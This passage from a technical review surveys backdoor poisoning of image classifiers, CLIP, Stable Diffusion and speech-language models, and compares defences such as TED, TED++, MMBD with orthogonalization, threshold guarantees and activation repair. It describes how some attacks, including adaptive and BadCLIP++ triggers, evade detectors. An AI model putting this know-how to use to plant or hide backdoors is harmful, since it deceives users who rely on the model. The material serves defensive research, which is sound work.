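The assumption failed at first in one of eight tests on CIFAR-10. With 5% of the data poisoned, networks trained on random halves had already learned the trigger fully, so another poisoned sample added nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. The AUROC was 0.61, but it rose to 0.99 when the researchers trained on 30% of the data instead of half. The argument for the assumption doesn't rule out this kind of failure. A successful attack guarantees that g rises steeply somewhere between no poison and all of it, but the method measures the slope at a single point, and a defender doesn't know where the steep rise is.

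With that change, the defence worked in all eight tests. After it removed the most suspicious 10% of images (20% in the difficult case), retrained networks labelled 83% to 85% of triggered pictures correctly, and clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. A method that needs less computation, based on the assumption that poison and clean data are incompatible, did about as well in six of the tests and clearly worse in one. The defence's stronger guarantee required training 100,000 networks for each test. Khaddaj and colleagues did not try the method on Qi and colleagues' attacks, which deliberately lower the trigger's strength.

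### Proofs of undetectability, and a limit on them

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. This cryptographic standard is stricter than evading a list of known detectors. The paper considers a dishonest training provider who keeps a secret key and can use it to flip the label of any input by changing the input slightly.

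The first construction works for any model, but it is guaranteed to be undetectable only if the detector can query the model without seeing its weights. The second guarantee holds even if the detector has the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that passes inputs through fixed random functions and trains a simple classifier on the results. A similar construction works for a small type of neural network. The provider follows the normal training procedure on clean data and tampers only with the random numbers, so an audit of the training set would find no poison. A spectral test of the model could succeed only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable.

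These proofs don't cover deep networks trained in the usual way. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) points out this restriction and reports a more general result against detectors that see the weights. The proofs don't cover data poisoning either. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably fail their standard, because spectral signatures find it so well. A customer could still block the second construction, even though it is undetectable, by supplying the random numbers and verifying that the provider used them.

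Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on attackers who poison training data with false labels. The network must learn from the attacker's labelled examples which inputs count as triggered. If ordinary training can learn this rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it the same way. If no efficient method can learn the rule, the attacker can't plant it by poisoning. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it affects the network only through the labels.

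Kaneko tested an easy secret rule and a hard one on four language models. For the easy rule, the attacker's models distinguished triggered inputs from others with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction reached 85% to 93%. For the hard rule, both stayed near 50%, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

Reconstructing a rule from known triggered inputs is a different task from detecting a backdoor. A defender with a suspicious training set usually has no known triggered inputs, so the result is most useful after an incident has revealed some. The proof also assumes that the triggered inputs used after training resemble those in the training set, so it doesn't strictly apply to attacks that train with a faint trigger and later use a stronger one, as blended poisoning often does.

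### How far published detection scores carry over

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defence papers and found that about 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, which contradicts the "almost never" in their introduction. The figure was about 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. Only nine papers measured how well the attacks they tested were hidden. BadNets and blended poisoning were the most common test attacks, so a typical published score measures performance against an attacker who isn't trying to hide in feature space.

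A defense's scores can fail to carry over to new settings, even against ordinary attacks. In Abad and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, attacks still succeeded 41% of the time on average after the spectral signatures defense was applied at a 0.5% poison rate, and 95% of the time at a 20% rate. This is probably largely because CIFAR-100 has small classes, so poison makes up a third of the target class at the 0.5% rate and about 95% at the 20% rate. The designers of spectral signatures had tested it with poison making up less than a tenth of the class.

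Differences in the share of poisoned samples can't explain every conflict between test results. Khaddaj and colleagues tested a BadNets-type attack on CIFAR-10 at a 1.5% poison rate, or about 13% of the target class. Without a defence, the network labelled 19.9% of triggered pictures correctly. The figure was 19.7% after activation clustering, 20.2% after SPECTRE and 31.0% after spectral signatures. In Qi and colleagues' tests, all three defences removed at least 98% of the BadNets samples at a lower poison rate of 0.3%. The two studies used different networks and implementations, and either difference could be responsible.

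Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they believe made several defences look less effective than they are. They also repeated one BadNets test ten times and found that the attack success rate after defence varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a single run's result may depend heavily on chance. On the full ImageNet dataset, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, only one defence kept accuracy high while reducing attack success to about 1% or less. A high score on CIFAR-10 is reasonable evidence that a defence will work against the same attack when a similar share of the target class is poisoned, but weak evidence that it will work under other conditions.

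The scores also rarely include the most common case, a model with no backdoor. Pichler and colleagues observed that the reported results for almost all defences cover only backdoored models, and Abad and colleagues found that most papers don't discuss how the defence affects a clean model. In their own tests, many defences lowered accuracy when there was no attack.

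## What can be audited without the training set?

A company that buys a finished classifier can't search the training set for poison, but it can check each input as it passes through the network, or look for a backdoor in the network before deploying it. Both approaches can detect BadNets with ten or fewer clean images per class. If the company finds a backdoor, it may be able to cancel the trigger's effect without retraining.

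### Following an input through the layers

A triggered cat may resemble a bird in the last layers of a network, but the first layers still receive a picture of a cat. Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, built a detector called TED on this difference. It works as follows:

1. Run a set of clean images from every class through the network and store their activations at each layer.
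2. Run the new input through the network and note the class it predicts.
3. At each layer, sort the clean images by their distance from the input, and record the rank of the first one that belongs to the predicted class.
4. Compare the resulting sequence of ranks with the sequences of the clean images, and flag the input if its sequence is unusual.

TED uses ranks rather than distances because layers differ in size, so a distance of 5 may be large in one layer and small in the next. In every layer, a rank of 1 means the input's nearest clean neighbour has the predicted label.

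Suppose a defender has five clean images for each of ten classes, 50 in all, and records six layers. The ranks in this table are invented. The network labels all three inputs "bird".

| Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean bird | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Triggered cat A | 9 | 14 | 23 | 17 | 3 | 1 |
| Triggered cat B | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

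Cat A is easy to catch because, in the third layer, 22 clean images of other classes are closer to it than any bird is, and birds become its nearest neighbours only at the end. Cat B has almost the same ranks as the clean bird, so TED would miss it.

Mo and colleagues designed TED to detect an attack of their own, in which every image has a different trigger and the triggers work on only one source class. With 20 clean images per class on CIFAR-10, TED caught every triggered input and flagged 5.5% of ordinary ones. SCAn, which compares classes, caught 36.5% of triggered inputs. Mo and colleagues left out attacks with a fixed class-wide trigger because existing detectors already handled them, so the evidence on BadNets and blended poisoning comes from later work.

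TED's detection performance can depend heavily on which layers it uses. In a four-layer network, its AUROC against one source-specific attack was 0.74 when it used only the convolutional layers, and 0.98 when it also used the activation functions' outputs and the linear layers. In an 18-layer network, the same change raised the AUROC only from 0.95 to 0.99.

Mo and colleagues also tested TED against attackers who know about it. Ranks change in jumps, so an attacker can't train on them directly. They tried three substitutes: keeping each poisoned sample closer to the target class than to any other class, pulling poisoned samples toward the target class's centre, and matching them to target images in the first few layers. TED still caught every triggered input. These tests used handwritten digits, whose classes are unusually easy to tell apart, so they are weak evidence for harder data.

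A cruder method, in which the attacker relabelled clean images from the source class as the target, worked better. This was meant to give triggered inputs clean neighbours in the target class. TED's detection rate stayed at 100% until the relabelled images replaced more than 20% of the class. When they replaced half of it, the detection rate fell to 50%, but the network also misclassified half of the target's clean images, which a customer would notice.

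### A limit on distance

Cat B could go undetected because ranks don't measure how far away a neighbour is. Even a point far from every clean image has a nearest neighbour. If clean birds are typically 3 apart in some layer, and cat B is 9 from the nearest bird and 10 from the nearest image of any other class, its rank is 1 even though it is far from all the birds.

TED++, from Le and colleagues, adds a limit on distance, based on the tube around a class manifold described in the first section. Images of birds should stay inside the bird class's tube at every layer, and an input that leaves the tube is suspicious whatever its rank.

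The defender has too few images to trace the manifold, so TED++ estimates the tube's radius from the clean images around the input. For each class, it takes the half of the clean images closest to the input (three out of five) and finds the largest distance between any two of them. The radius is the largest of these distances across all classes. If the nearest clean image of the predicted class is farther from the input than this radius, TED++ replaces the rank with the worst possible value, the total number of clean images. Otherwise it keeps the ordinary rank.

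If there are 50 clean images and cat B lies outside the tube in layers 3 and 4, cat B's sequence changes from 5, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1 to 5, 2, 50, 50, 1, 1. The squared distance between cat B's sequence and the clean bird's rises from 2 to 4,803.

The last step doesn't compare an input with a single clean sequence. TED++ applies principal component analysis to the clean images' sequences and keeps the main directions in which they vary, as the columns of a matrix U. It then rebuilds the input's sequence R from those directions alone and measures what is missing:

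e = ‖R − UUᵀR‖²

The input is suspicious if e exceeds a threshold set on clean images. Common variation, such as high ranks in the first layer, therefore doesn't make an input suspicious.

All classes share one radius, taken from the most varied class, so a class with widely scattered images loosens the limit for every other class. The published formula also gives a radius of zero when there are two clean images per class, because half of two is one image. Le and colleagues report good results in that case, so their code presumably follows another description in the paper, which measures the distance from the nearest clean image to its own neighbours.

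Le and colleagues based the method on plots of four layers in a CIFAR-10 network. Triggered inputs started among the clean images, drifted off the class manifold in the middle layers and rejoined it near the end. In the third of the four layers, most of them had left the tube but still had the best possible rank. The plots were two-dimensional UMAP projections, which distort distances much as t-SNE does, and the attack was one where the attacker controls training. The detection results are better evidence that the middle layers can be used to tell triggered inputs from clean ones.

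### Results with very few clean images

The next table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. TED and TED++ used five clean images per class. The adapted attacks are the ones Qi and colleagues designed to reduce separation, and they made the training-set audits almost ineffective. IBD-PSC, a detector from 2024, amplifies activations inside the network and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

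| Attack | TED | TED++ | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.968 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Blended | 0.992 | 0.921 | 0.995 |
| Adapted patch | 0.864 | 0.996 | 0.886 |
| Adapted blend | 0.623 | 0.931 | 0.859 |
| Source-specific | 0.686 | 1.000 | 0.834 |
| Average of nine attacks | 0.830 | 0.967 | 0.888 |

TED++ is far better than TED against attacks that hide in feature space. Against the two standard class-wide attacks, its distance limit adds little or makes detection worse, and IBD-PSC does at least as well without examining distances. The ranking differs on traffic signs, where TED++ scores higher than IBD-PSC for blended poisoning (0.996 versus 0.912) but lower for BadNets (0.938 versus 0.964).

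TED's lead on blended triggers may be partly luck. The published AUROC and F1 values for TED and TED++ fit a test with only 50 triggered and 50 clean inputs, where an AUROC near 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.03. The lead also depends on the number of clean images per class:

| Clean images per class | Blended: TED | Blended: TED++ | Nine attacks: TED | Nine attacks: TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
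| 20 | 0.977 | 0.998 | 0.870 | 0.992 |
| 10 | 0.984 | 0.971 | 0.836 | 0.985 |
| 5 | 0.992 | 0.921 | 0.830 | 0.967 |
| 2 | 0.368 | 0.884 | 0.692 | 0.946 |

TED++'s scores on blended triggers fall steadily as the number of clean images decreases. This may be because a radius based on two or three images is often too small, so clean inputs fall outside the tube. TED's scores rise slightly and then collapse. The rise is probably noise, since there is no obvious reason why fewer clean images should help TED.

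A defender may have no clean images for some classes. When the network predicts one of those classes, TED++ uses the most probable class that has clean images instead. With no clean images for four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, its average AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.880. The drop was larger for the standard attacks, from 0.994 to 0.866 for BadNets and from 0.921 to 0.777 for blended poisoning. If the target class has no clean images, TED++ compares triggered inputs with the wrong class, so it cannot measure whether they resemble real members of the target.

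### Controlling false alarms

A defender can't choose a detection threshold from an AUROC alone. TED's usual setting flags about 5% of clean inputs, even if the network has no backdoor. Mo and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold, four standard deviations above the average clean score. It caught 92.4% of triggered inputs on a backdoored CIFAR-10 network and flagged 0.7% of inputs on a clean one. If the false-alarm rate were also 0.7% on the backdoored network, and 1 input in 1,000 had the trigger, about 12% of the flagged inputs would have the trigger.

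Those rates describe one experiment. Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, set the threshold in a way that guarantees a limit on false alarms. The guarantee works for any detector that gives each input a score. The defender chooses a maximum false-alarm rate α and a probability δ that the guarantee fails, computes the scores of n clean images, and picks the threshold λ for which

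(share of clean scores at or below λ) = 1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

The square root is a safety margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shares measured on n images are within this margin of the true shares at every threshold, so the true false-alarm rate stays below α.

The margin shrinks slowly as the number of clean images grows. Xian and colleagues used 1,000 images, which gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points when δ is 5%. A defender who wants at most 5% false alarms must then set a threshold that only 0.7% of the clean images exceed. The TED++ experiments used 50 images, which gives a margin of 19 points, so a false-alarm limit below 19% has no guarantee. Guaranteeing the 0.1% limit required in the earlier example with rare triggers would take about 1.8 million clean images.

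The formula covers every possible threshold at once, but the defender needs only one, so a simpler rule works much better. If the threshold is the highest score among the n clean images, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds α is (1 − α)ⁿ. For α = 0.1% and a 5% chance of failure, about 3,000 images are enough. Xian and colleagues use the highest score when α is smaller than the safety margin, but their theorem doesn't cover that case.

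Both rules assume that the scores of the clean images and of future clean inputs are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. A new camera or a change of season can break this assumption, and so can the way the defender computes the scores. Xian and colleagues' score is a squared Mahalanobis distance in the layer before the final linear layer, using a single mean and a single shrinkage estimate of the covariance for all classes. If the defender estimates the covariance from the same images that set the threshold, those images will look more typical than new ones, and the true false-alarm rate will be higher than the guaranteed rate.

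Xian and colleagues deal with this by increasing the shrinkage until a statistical test finds no difference between the scores of images used to estimate the covariance and those of held-out images. They settled on an equal mix of the estimated covariance and one with the same variance in every direction. In their experiments, the false-alarm rate matched the theoretical limit. Passing the test doesn't prove that the two score distributions are equal, though. A defender could avoid the problem by setting the threshold on images not used to estimate the covariance.

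Heavy shrinkage also has a drawback. It should weaken detection when the trigger moves inputs along a direction in which clean data vary little, as argued in an earlier section. On traffic signs, the AUROC for blended triggers fell from 0.954 to 0.891 as the share of the round cloud rose from 30% to 60%. On CIFAR-10 it hardly changed, falling from 0.971 to 0.963.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that never flagged anything would satisfy it. To find a good score, Xian and colleagues analysed a simple case in which clean data are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, the classifier is linear with weight vector θ, and the trigger adds a vector of known length. The most effective trigger then points along θ, so the defender can work out the trigger vector γ from the classifier. The best possible test for an input z compares two Mahalanobis distances:

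zᵀΣ⁻¹z − (z − γ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − γ)

The value is high if z is far from the clean mean and close to where the trigger would put it. In a real network the defender doesn't know γ, so Xian and colleagues drop the second term. The full test measures z along a single direction, because the quadratic parts of the two terms cancel. Dropping the second term leaves an ordinary Mahalanobis test, which loses sensitivity when z has many dimensions.

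It still worked well on the standard attacks. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 1.00 for BadNets and 0.96 for blended poisoning, compared with 1.00 and 0.86 for a detector based on Euclidean distance. On traffic signs, it scored 0.99 and 0.90, compared with 0.97 and 0.69. Varying the share of poison between 0.3% and 5% of the training set made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, where the scores stayed at 0.99 and 0.96. Using trusted clean images avoids the masking that makes training-set audits depend on the share of poison.

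### Looking for a backdoor in the model itself

Checking inputs can reveal a backdoor only while someone is using the trigger, so a customer who wants to find one beforehand must examine the network itself. For each class, MMBD, a detector from 2024, starts from random pixels and adjusts them to make that class's margin over all others as large as possible. A class with an unusually large margin is the suspected target, since a trigger adds another way to raise its score.

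An easily recognised clean class can also reach a large margin. In December 2025, Yang and colleagues addressed this with class subspace orthogonalization, which looks for evidence of a class in directions its ordinary features don't use.

The derivation uses a linear classifier. It assumes that a clean class's weight vector is a positive combination of that class's training samples, and that the target's weight vector also includes a triggered sample. The highest score an input of length 1 can reach for a class is the length of the class's weight vector. If the input must also be at right angles to all the clean samples of the class, the highest score for a clean class is zero. The target class can still get a positive score from the part of the triggered sample that clean target samples can't reproduce.

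An invented classifier has three features: feathers, wheels and a white square. Its weight vectors are (0, 5, 0) for "truck" and (3, 0, 1) for "bird", the target class.

| Class | Highest score, any direction | Highest score at right angles to the class's own features |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 5.0 | 0 |
| Bird (target) | 3.2 | 1 |

The plain search would flag trucks, but the restricted search flags birds. In a real network, a clean class such as trucks will usually have a nonzero score, unlike in this example. Training with cross-entropy also pushes a class's weight vector away from samples of other classes, and those contributions can survive the restriction. The method therefore works only if the target's score stands out from those of the clean classes.

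In a deep network, Yang and colleagues replace the strict requirement with a penalty. They first use about ten clean images per class to learn a mask for each class, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every feature in the last convolutional layer. The features that pass the mask should be enough to recognise the class, and the rest should not. They then repeat the search for the largest margin, but subtract a penalty that grows with the similarity between the candidate input's features and the masked features of real class members. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and negative values incur no penalty.

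For each attack, they trained ten backdoored networks and ran every detector five times on each. They chose roughly the lowest poison rate at which the attack still succeeded about 90% of the time. A detection counted only if it identified the right target class. The faded patch, which the paper calls "blend", is 3×3 at 20% opacity. All the attacks in the table are class-wide, and the poison rates are shares of the whole training set.

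| Data set | Networks | Poison rate | Correct verdicts, MMBD | Correct verdicts, with orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 0% | 86% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 0.1% | 82% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | Faded patch | 5% | 98% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | Clean | 0% | 76% | 86% |
| Traffic signs | BadNets | 0.1% | 52% | 78% |
| Traffic signs | Faded patch | 0.5% | 78% | 98% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 40 classes | Clean | 0% | 78% | 88% |
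| Tiny ImageNet, 40 classes | BadNets | 1% | 96% | 98% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 40 classes | Faded patch | 10% | 100% | 100% |

The method found more backdoors and raised fewer false alarms on all three data sets, except where MMBD was already perfect. Each figure comes from only ten networks, so a difference of ten percentage points on one data set could be chance, but the differences all favored the method. The method also improved two detectors that search for the trigger itself. Neural Cleanse, the best known of these, went from detecting 90% of BadNets backdoors on CIFAR-10 to detecting 100%, but its accuracy on clean networks didn't improve (72% before, 70% after).

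If 1 network in 100 has a backdoor, a detector that catches 92% of backdoored networks and falsely flags 4% of clean ones will be wrong about roughly four of every five networks it flags.

An audit can work with only a few clean images per class. In an experiment with BadNets on one source class, five images per class gave a 96% detection rate and correct verdicts on 92% of clean networks. With one image per class, these rates fell to 84% and 70%. Mislabelling 30% of the clean images lowered detection from 96% to 90%.

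Source-specific attacks are harder to detect. Like Tang and colleagues, Yang and colleagues added cover images, which contain the trigger but are correctly labelled. Detection fell from 96% to 70%, and to 46% when there were three times as many cover images as mislabelled ones. Cover images stop the trigger from working by itself, so an input made of the trigger alone produces a smaller margin.

### Do triggered inputs really rejoin the target class?

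Class subspace orthogonalization requires the trigger's features to differ from the target class's own in the last convolutional layer. This is hard to reconcile with the account in which triggered inputs drift away and then return. To check the assumption, Yang and colleagues measured cosine similarity at four depths of CIFAR-10 networks. In each pair of columns, the first compares triggered images from other classes with clean target images, and the second compares clean target images with each other. Both use only the features that the mask assigns to the target class.

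| Convolutional layer | BadNets, triggered | BadNets, clean target | Faded patch, triggered | Faded patch, clean target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 9th | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 13th | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 17th (last) | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

The gap is widest in the last layer, where Le and colleagues' plots show the two groups back together. Yang and colleagues also measured six other attacks. For five of them, the gap is again widest in the last layer. For the sixth, which reduces the number of colours in the image, the gap is slightly wider in the 13th layer than in the last.

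The studies used different attacks and different measures, and the return to the target class near the end of the network appears only in two-dimensional plots. The BadNets networks also had very low poison rates, which may leave triggered inputs less similar to the target. At the least, the return isn't a general rule. TED and TED++ don't depend on it, since they need a difference in only some layers.

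An attacker can try to remove the difference that orthogonalization relies on. Yang and colleagues built a trigger from the target class's own features, using random pieces of a dog's face to make the model classify images as "dog". As the opacity of the pieces rose from 20% to 80%, the similarity between triggered images and real dogs rose from 0.40 to 0.64, close to the 0.67 between real dogs. Detection fell only from 100% to 90%. At 80% opacity, the dog's features are also clearly visible, so the attack loses most of its stealth.

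The method also found 98% of the backdoors planted with Qi and colleagues' adapted blend attack. Attackers who control training evaded detection more often. Tan and Shokri's method trains the network to give triggered and clean inputs similar features. MMBD found none of the backdoors planted this way, and the improved version found 40%.

### Repairing the features

A customer who finds a backdoor can refuse the network, but may have no replacement. The usual repair is to retrain the network on clean images, which can lower its accuracy if only a few are available. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to undo the trigger's effect on each neuron without changing the trained weights.

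One repair method is based on the idea that a trigger shifts the activations of different inputs in a similar direction. The BadNets patch visibly shifted the distribution of a neuron's activations in the second-to-last layer of a poisoned ResNet-18, but hardly shifted it in a clean network. The method maps the shifted distribution back to the clean one.

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 2 for clean cats, with a standard deviation of 1, and 5 for triggered cats, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The repair replaces an activation a with

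2 + (a − 5) × (1 / 0.5)

so a triggered cat with an activation of 5.5, one standard deviation above the triggered average, gets 3, one standard deviation above the clean average.

Many networks already contain a layer that can do this. Batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean m from each neuron's input and divides by a stored standard deviation √v. Li and colleagues work out the replacement values for a two-class model. Clean images of the source class have mean −μ and standard deviation σ in every direction, the trigger shifts the mean by ε, and triggered images have standard deviation σ_b. With r = σ_b/σ, a neuron with weight vector w needs

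m* = r·m + (r − 1)·w·μ + w·ε

√v* = r·√v

The paper prints the second formula without the square roots, but the variances match only with them. If the trigger doesn't change the spread, r is 1 and the correction reduces to subtracting w·ε, the trigger's shift as measured at the neuron. Ahlers and colleagues did something close to this when they subtracted a trigger's average displacement and recovered the true labels.

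Li and colleagues also prove that partial correction helps in this model. As the stored values move from the originals toward the corrected ones, the share of triggered inputs that get their true label rises steadily. The proof requires that the network misclassifies less than half of each clean class, that the attack succeeds more than half the time, and that triggered inputs vary no more than clean ones. The last condition is plausible because the triggered groups in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* were all tighter than their clean counterparts.

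In the two-class model, every triggered input comes from the same source class, so the defender knows which clean distribution to restore. A class-wide backdoor with ten classes has several source classes, and triggered cats and trucks need different corrections if the trigger has suppressed their original features by different amounts. As with the subtraction by Ahlers and colleagues, a single correction works only at a layer that still separates cats from trucks.

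The repair also depends on finding the trigger first. The defender has no triggered inputs, so Li and colleagues take an estimated trigger from a detector such as Neural Cleanse, paste it onto clean images and measure the resulting shift. If the estimate is poor, the correction will be too. Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern and a mask that together turn other classes into the target, and it favours small masks, so it suits a BadNets patch better than a cartoon blended over the whole image.

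Li and colleagues recommend repairing a network only after a detector has found a backdoor, because an unnecessary repair reduces accuracy and takes computing time. But if the detector misses the backdoor, the customer's network goes unrepaired.

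## Does the same happen in pretrained encoders and language models?

A pretrained encoder turns an image, a sentence or a recording into an embedding, and whoever builds on the encoder adds the labels. Because the encoder has no target class, an attacker aims triggered inputs at a region of embedding space, such as the area around the embedding of the word "banana". In the best-measured case, the embeddings of triggered images are near that of the word but away from those of real banana photographs.

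### A caption in place of a class

OpenAI trained CLIP, an encoder released in 2021, on about 400 million images with captions. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and training makes the embeddings of an image and its caption similar. To classify an image, a user writes a caption for each class ("a photo of a banana") and picks the one whose embedding is most similar to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples.

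The caption embeddings do the job of the weight vectors in a classifier's last layer. Let t be the embedding of a picture's own caption, t_j that of caption j in the training batch, and p_j the probability the model gives to caption j as the match. If we ignore the scaling of embeddings to length 1, the image half of the loss pushes the picture's embedding along

t − Σ_j p_j t_j

The earlier formula for a poisoned sample also applies here, with captions in place of classes. If an attacker captions triggered pictures "a photo of banana", CLIP's training moves their embeddings toward that caption's embedding, regardless of where the embeddings of real banana pictures are. In a classifier, real birds and triggered cats share one label and therefore one weight vector. Real banana pictures come with many different captions, so CLIP's training does less to bring them together with the triggered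 pictures.

### Near the caption, away from the photographs

In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen attacks on a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. They poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 image–caption pairs (0.3%), with "banana" as the target. The table gives attack success in three situations. In the last, they froze the encoder and trained a new linear classifier for it on clean ImageNet photographs.

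| Attack | Zero-shot | After fine-tuning on clean pairs | New linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.0% | 64.5% | 0.19% |
| Blended noise | 99.6% | 57.9% | 0.01% |
| BadCLIP (2024) | 98.8% | 92.5% | 76.0% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 99.99% | 87.4% |

The last column is good evidence of where the triggered images lie in feature space. The new classifier learned where photographs of bananas lie, and it labelled almost no BadNets or blended images "banana". Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. The triggered images must have been outside the region of the banana photographs, even though the banana caption was the closest caption to them. BadCLIP++ uses a trigger chosen to put images near the average banana photograph, and its backdoor still mostly works with the new classifier.

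*CleanCLIP* (2023) reported a similar arrangement in an earlier poisoned model. Clean images of the target class lay among the other clean images, at a distance of 1.5 from the triggered ones, where the maximum is 2 if the embeddings have length 1. Retraining the model with the paper's defence reduced this distance to 0.5. Here, triggered images being closer to the target class was a sign of repair, because once the trigger stops working, the model embeds them like ordinary images.

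For BadCLIP++, the evidence that triggered images approach the banana photographs comes mainly from two-dimensional plots. On a PCA plot, the mean of its triggered images lies closer to the photographs' mean than BadCLIP's does, though the projection could hide a remaining gap. On a t-SNE plot, BadCLIP's triggered images are more tightly grouped than clean ones by one measure of cluster size and less tightly grouped by another. The numerical distances that Liang and colleagues report are between captions. With the same trigger, the attack succeeded 93.9% of the time when poisoned captions were at an average distance of 0.19 from real banana captions, and 98.9% of the time when the distance was 0.11.

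They also offer a reason why closeness helps a backdoor survive clean training. Let u be the vector from the mean of the other images to the mean of the banana photographs, and Δ the vector from the banana mean to the triggered mean. Clean training pushes embeddings along u, while the backdoor needs a push along u + Δ. Since

u·(u + Δ) ≥ ‖u‖(‖u‖ − ‖Δ‖)

the two pushes don't conflict if Δ is shorter than u. (The version for the network's weights needs a stricter condition, because a change in the weights moves embeddings further in some directions than in others.) The measured agreement was slight. The cosine between the two gradients averaged 0.03 for BadCLIP++ and was positive in 75% of batches, compared with about zero and 42% for BadCLIP.

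### What a later model inherits

A trigger can still cause errors in a new classifier that doesn't include the attacker's target class. A classifier built on the BadNets encoder to read photographs of house numbers had no banana class, which was the attacker's target, but it misclassified 86.9% of triggered images, compared with 40.9% of clean ones. The Swedish traffic-sign experiment in the original BadNets paper had a similar result.

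The attack's success also depends on the encoder, and architecture doesn't explain the differences. When Liang and colleagues repeated the linear-classifier test on a CLIP model with a vision transformer, BadNets succeeded 0.05% of the time, about the same as with the ResNet. In three other image–text models, ALBEF, FLAVA and UniCL, it succeeded between 31% and 51% of the time. ALBEF and FLAVA also use vision transformers, so these results don't support the claim that transformers generally pass on backdoors more readily than convolutional networks.

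*Where Do Backdoors Live?* tested whether a backdoor survives when one part of a poisoned speech system is reused. The system had an audio encoder, a small connecting network and a language model that answers questions about the recording, and the trigger was a typewriter click. When the researchers froze the poisoned encoder and trained the other two parts on clean data, the backdoor for emotion still succeeded 63.5% of the time, while those for transcription, gender and age failed. Reusing only the poisoned connector or only the poisoned language model gave success rates of 17% to 19% for emotion, close to guessing among six emotions.

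The size of the shift inside the encoder poorly predicted which backdoor survived. The researchers compared embeddings of the same recordings with and without the click. In the poisoned encoder, the average cosine similarity was 0.62 for the transcription backdoor, the largest shift, and between 0.77 and 0.87 for the others. After the connector, which was trained on clean data, the similarity was back near 1 for every backdoor except emotion, where it was 0.93. The researchers suggest that the emotion backdoor survived because a recording can plausibly fit several emotions, so clean training contradicts the false label less strongly.

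### Concepts near the target

An attack on a region of embedding space can also disturb other inputs that map there. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, studied this in Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text prompts. One backdoor in its text encoder made the model produce black-and-white pictures when the prompt contained a trigger character. When a user requested a black-and-white photo of a cat but left out the trigger, the poisoned model produced a colour one.

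They measured the damage by running the same prompt x through the clean and the poisoned encoder:

drift(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_poisoned(x))

They did this for 120 prompts related to the target style and 120 neutral ones, none with a trigger. The average drift of the related prompts was 9.4 times that of the neutral ones for the black-and-white backdoor, 3.2 times for one targeting blurry pictures, and 1.5 times for one targeting dogs. Some related prompts moved far more than the average.

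Chen and Zhu's explanation is that the attack trains the encoder toward two goals at once. It has to bring triggered prompts to the target and keep ordinary prompts where they were. If the target itself, x₀, hardly moves, the drift of a nearby prompt x₀ + δ is roughly

J(x₀)δ

where J describes how quickly the drift changes around the target. The drift of related prompts did change faster from one prompt to the next than the drift of neutral ones, and it followed fewer directions. The failed cat prompt fits this account less well, because it names the target style itself, which the model assumes to be nearly fixed.

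Averages over ordinary test prompts hide this damage because few of the prompts mention the target. Average accuracy hid a similar loss in the target class of the first BadNets traffic-sign detectors. A defender who has the original encoder could look for such drift, but benign fine-tuning also shifts the representations of the concepts it covers, so drift alone doesn't prove an attack.

### Speech embeddings split by voice

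*Where Do Backdoors Live?* also ran activation clustering on the speech encoder, using the standard two clusters, and found no separate poisoned group for any of the four tasks. In three of them, the recordings split by the speaker's gender instead. For the age backdoor, one cluster was 98% male and 35% poisoned. In the fourth task, gender, the target class was "female" and the poisoned recordings were of men. A split by gender would have found them, but the clusters didn't split that way.

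With four clusters, the method put the poisoned samples in their own cluster for every task. The researchers found that number by trial and error, which a defender without labels for the poison couldn't do. Using more clusters also creates more clean clusters that could be mistaken for the poisoned one. In the emotion task, for example, 84% of one cluster was recordings of "It's eleven o'clock", one of the twelve sentences in the data set.

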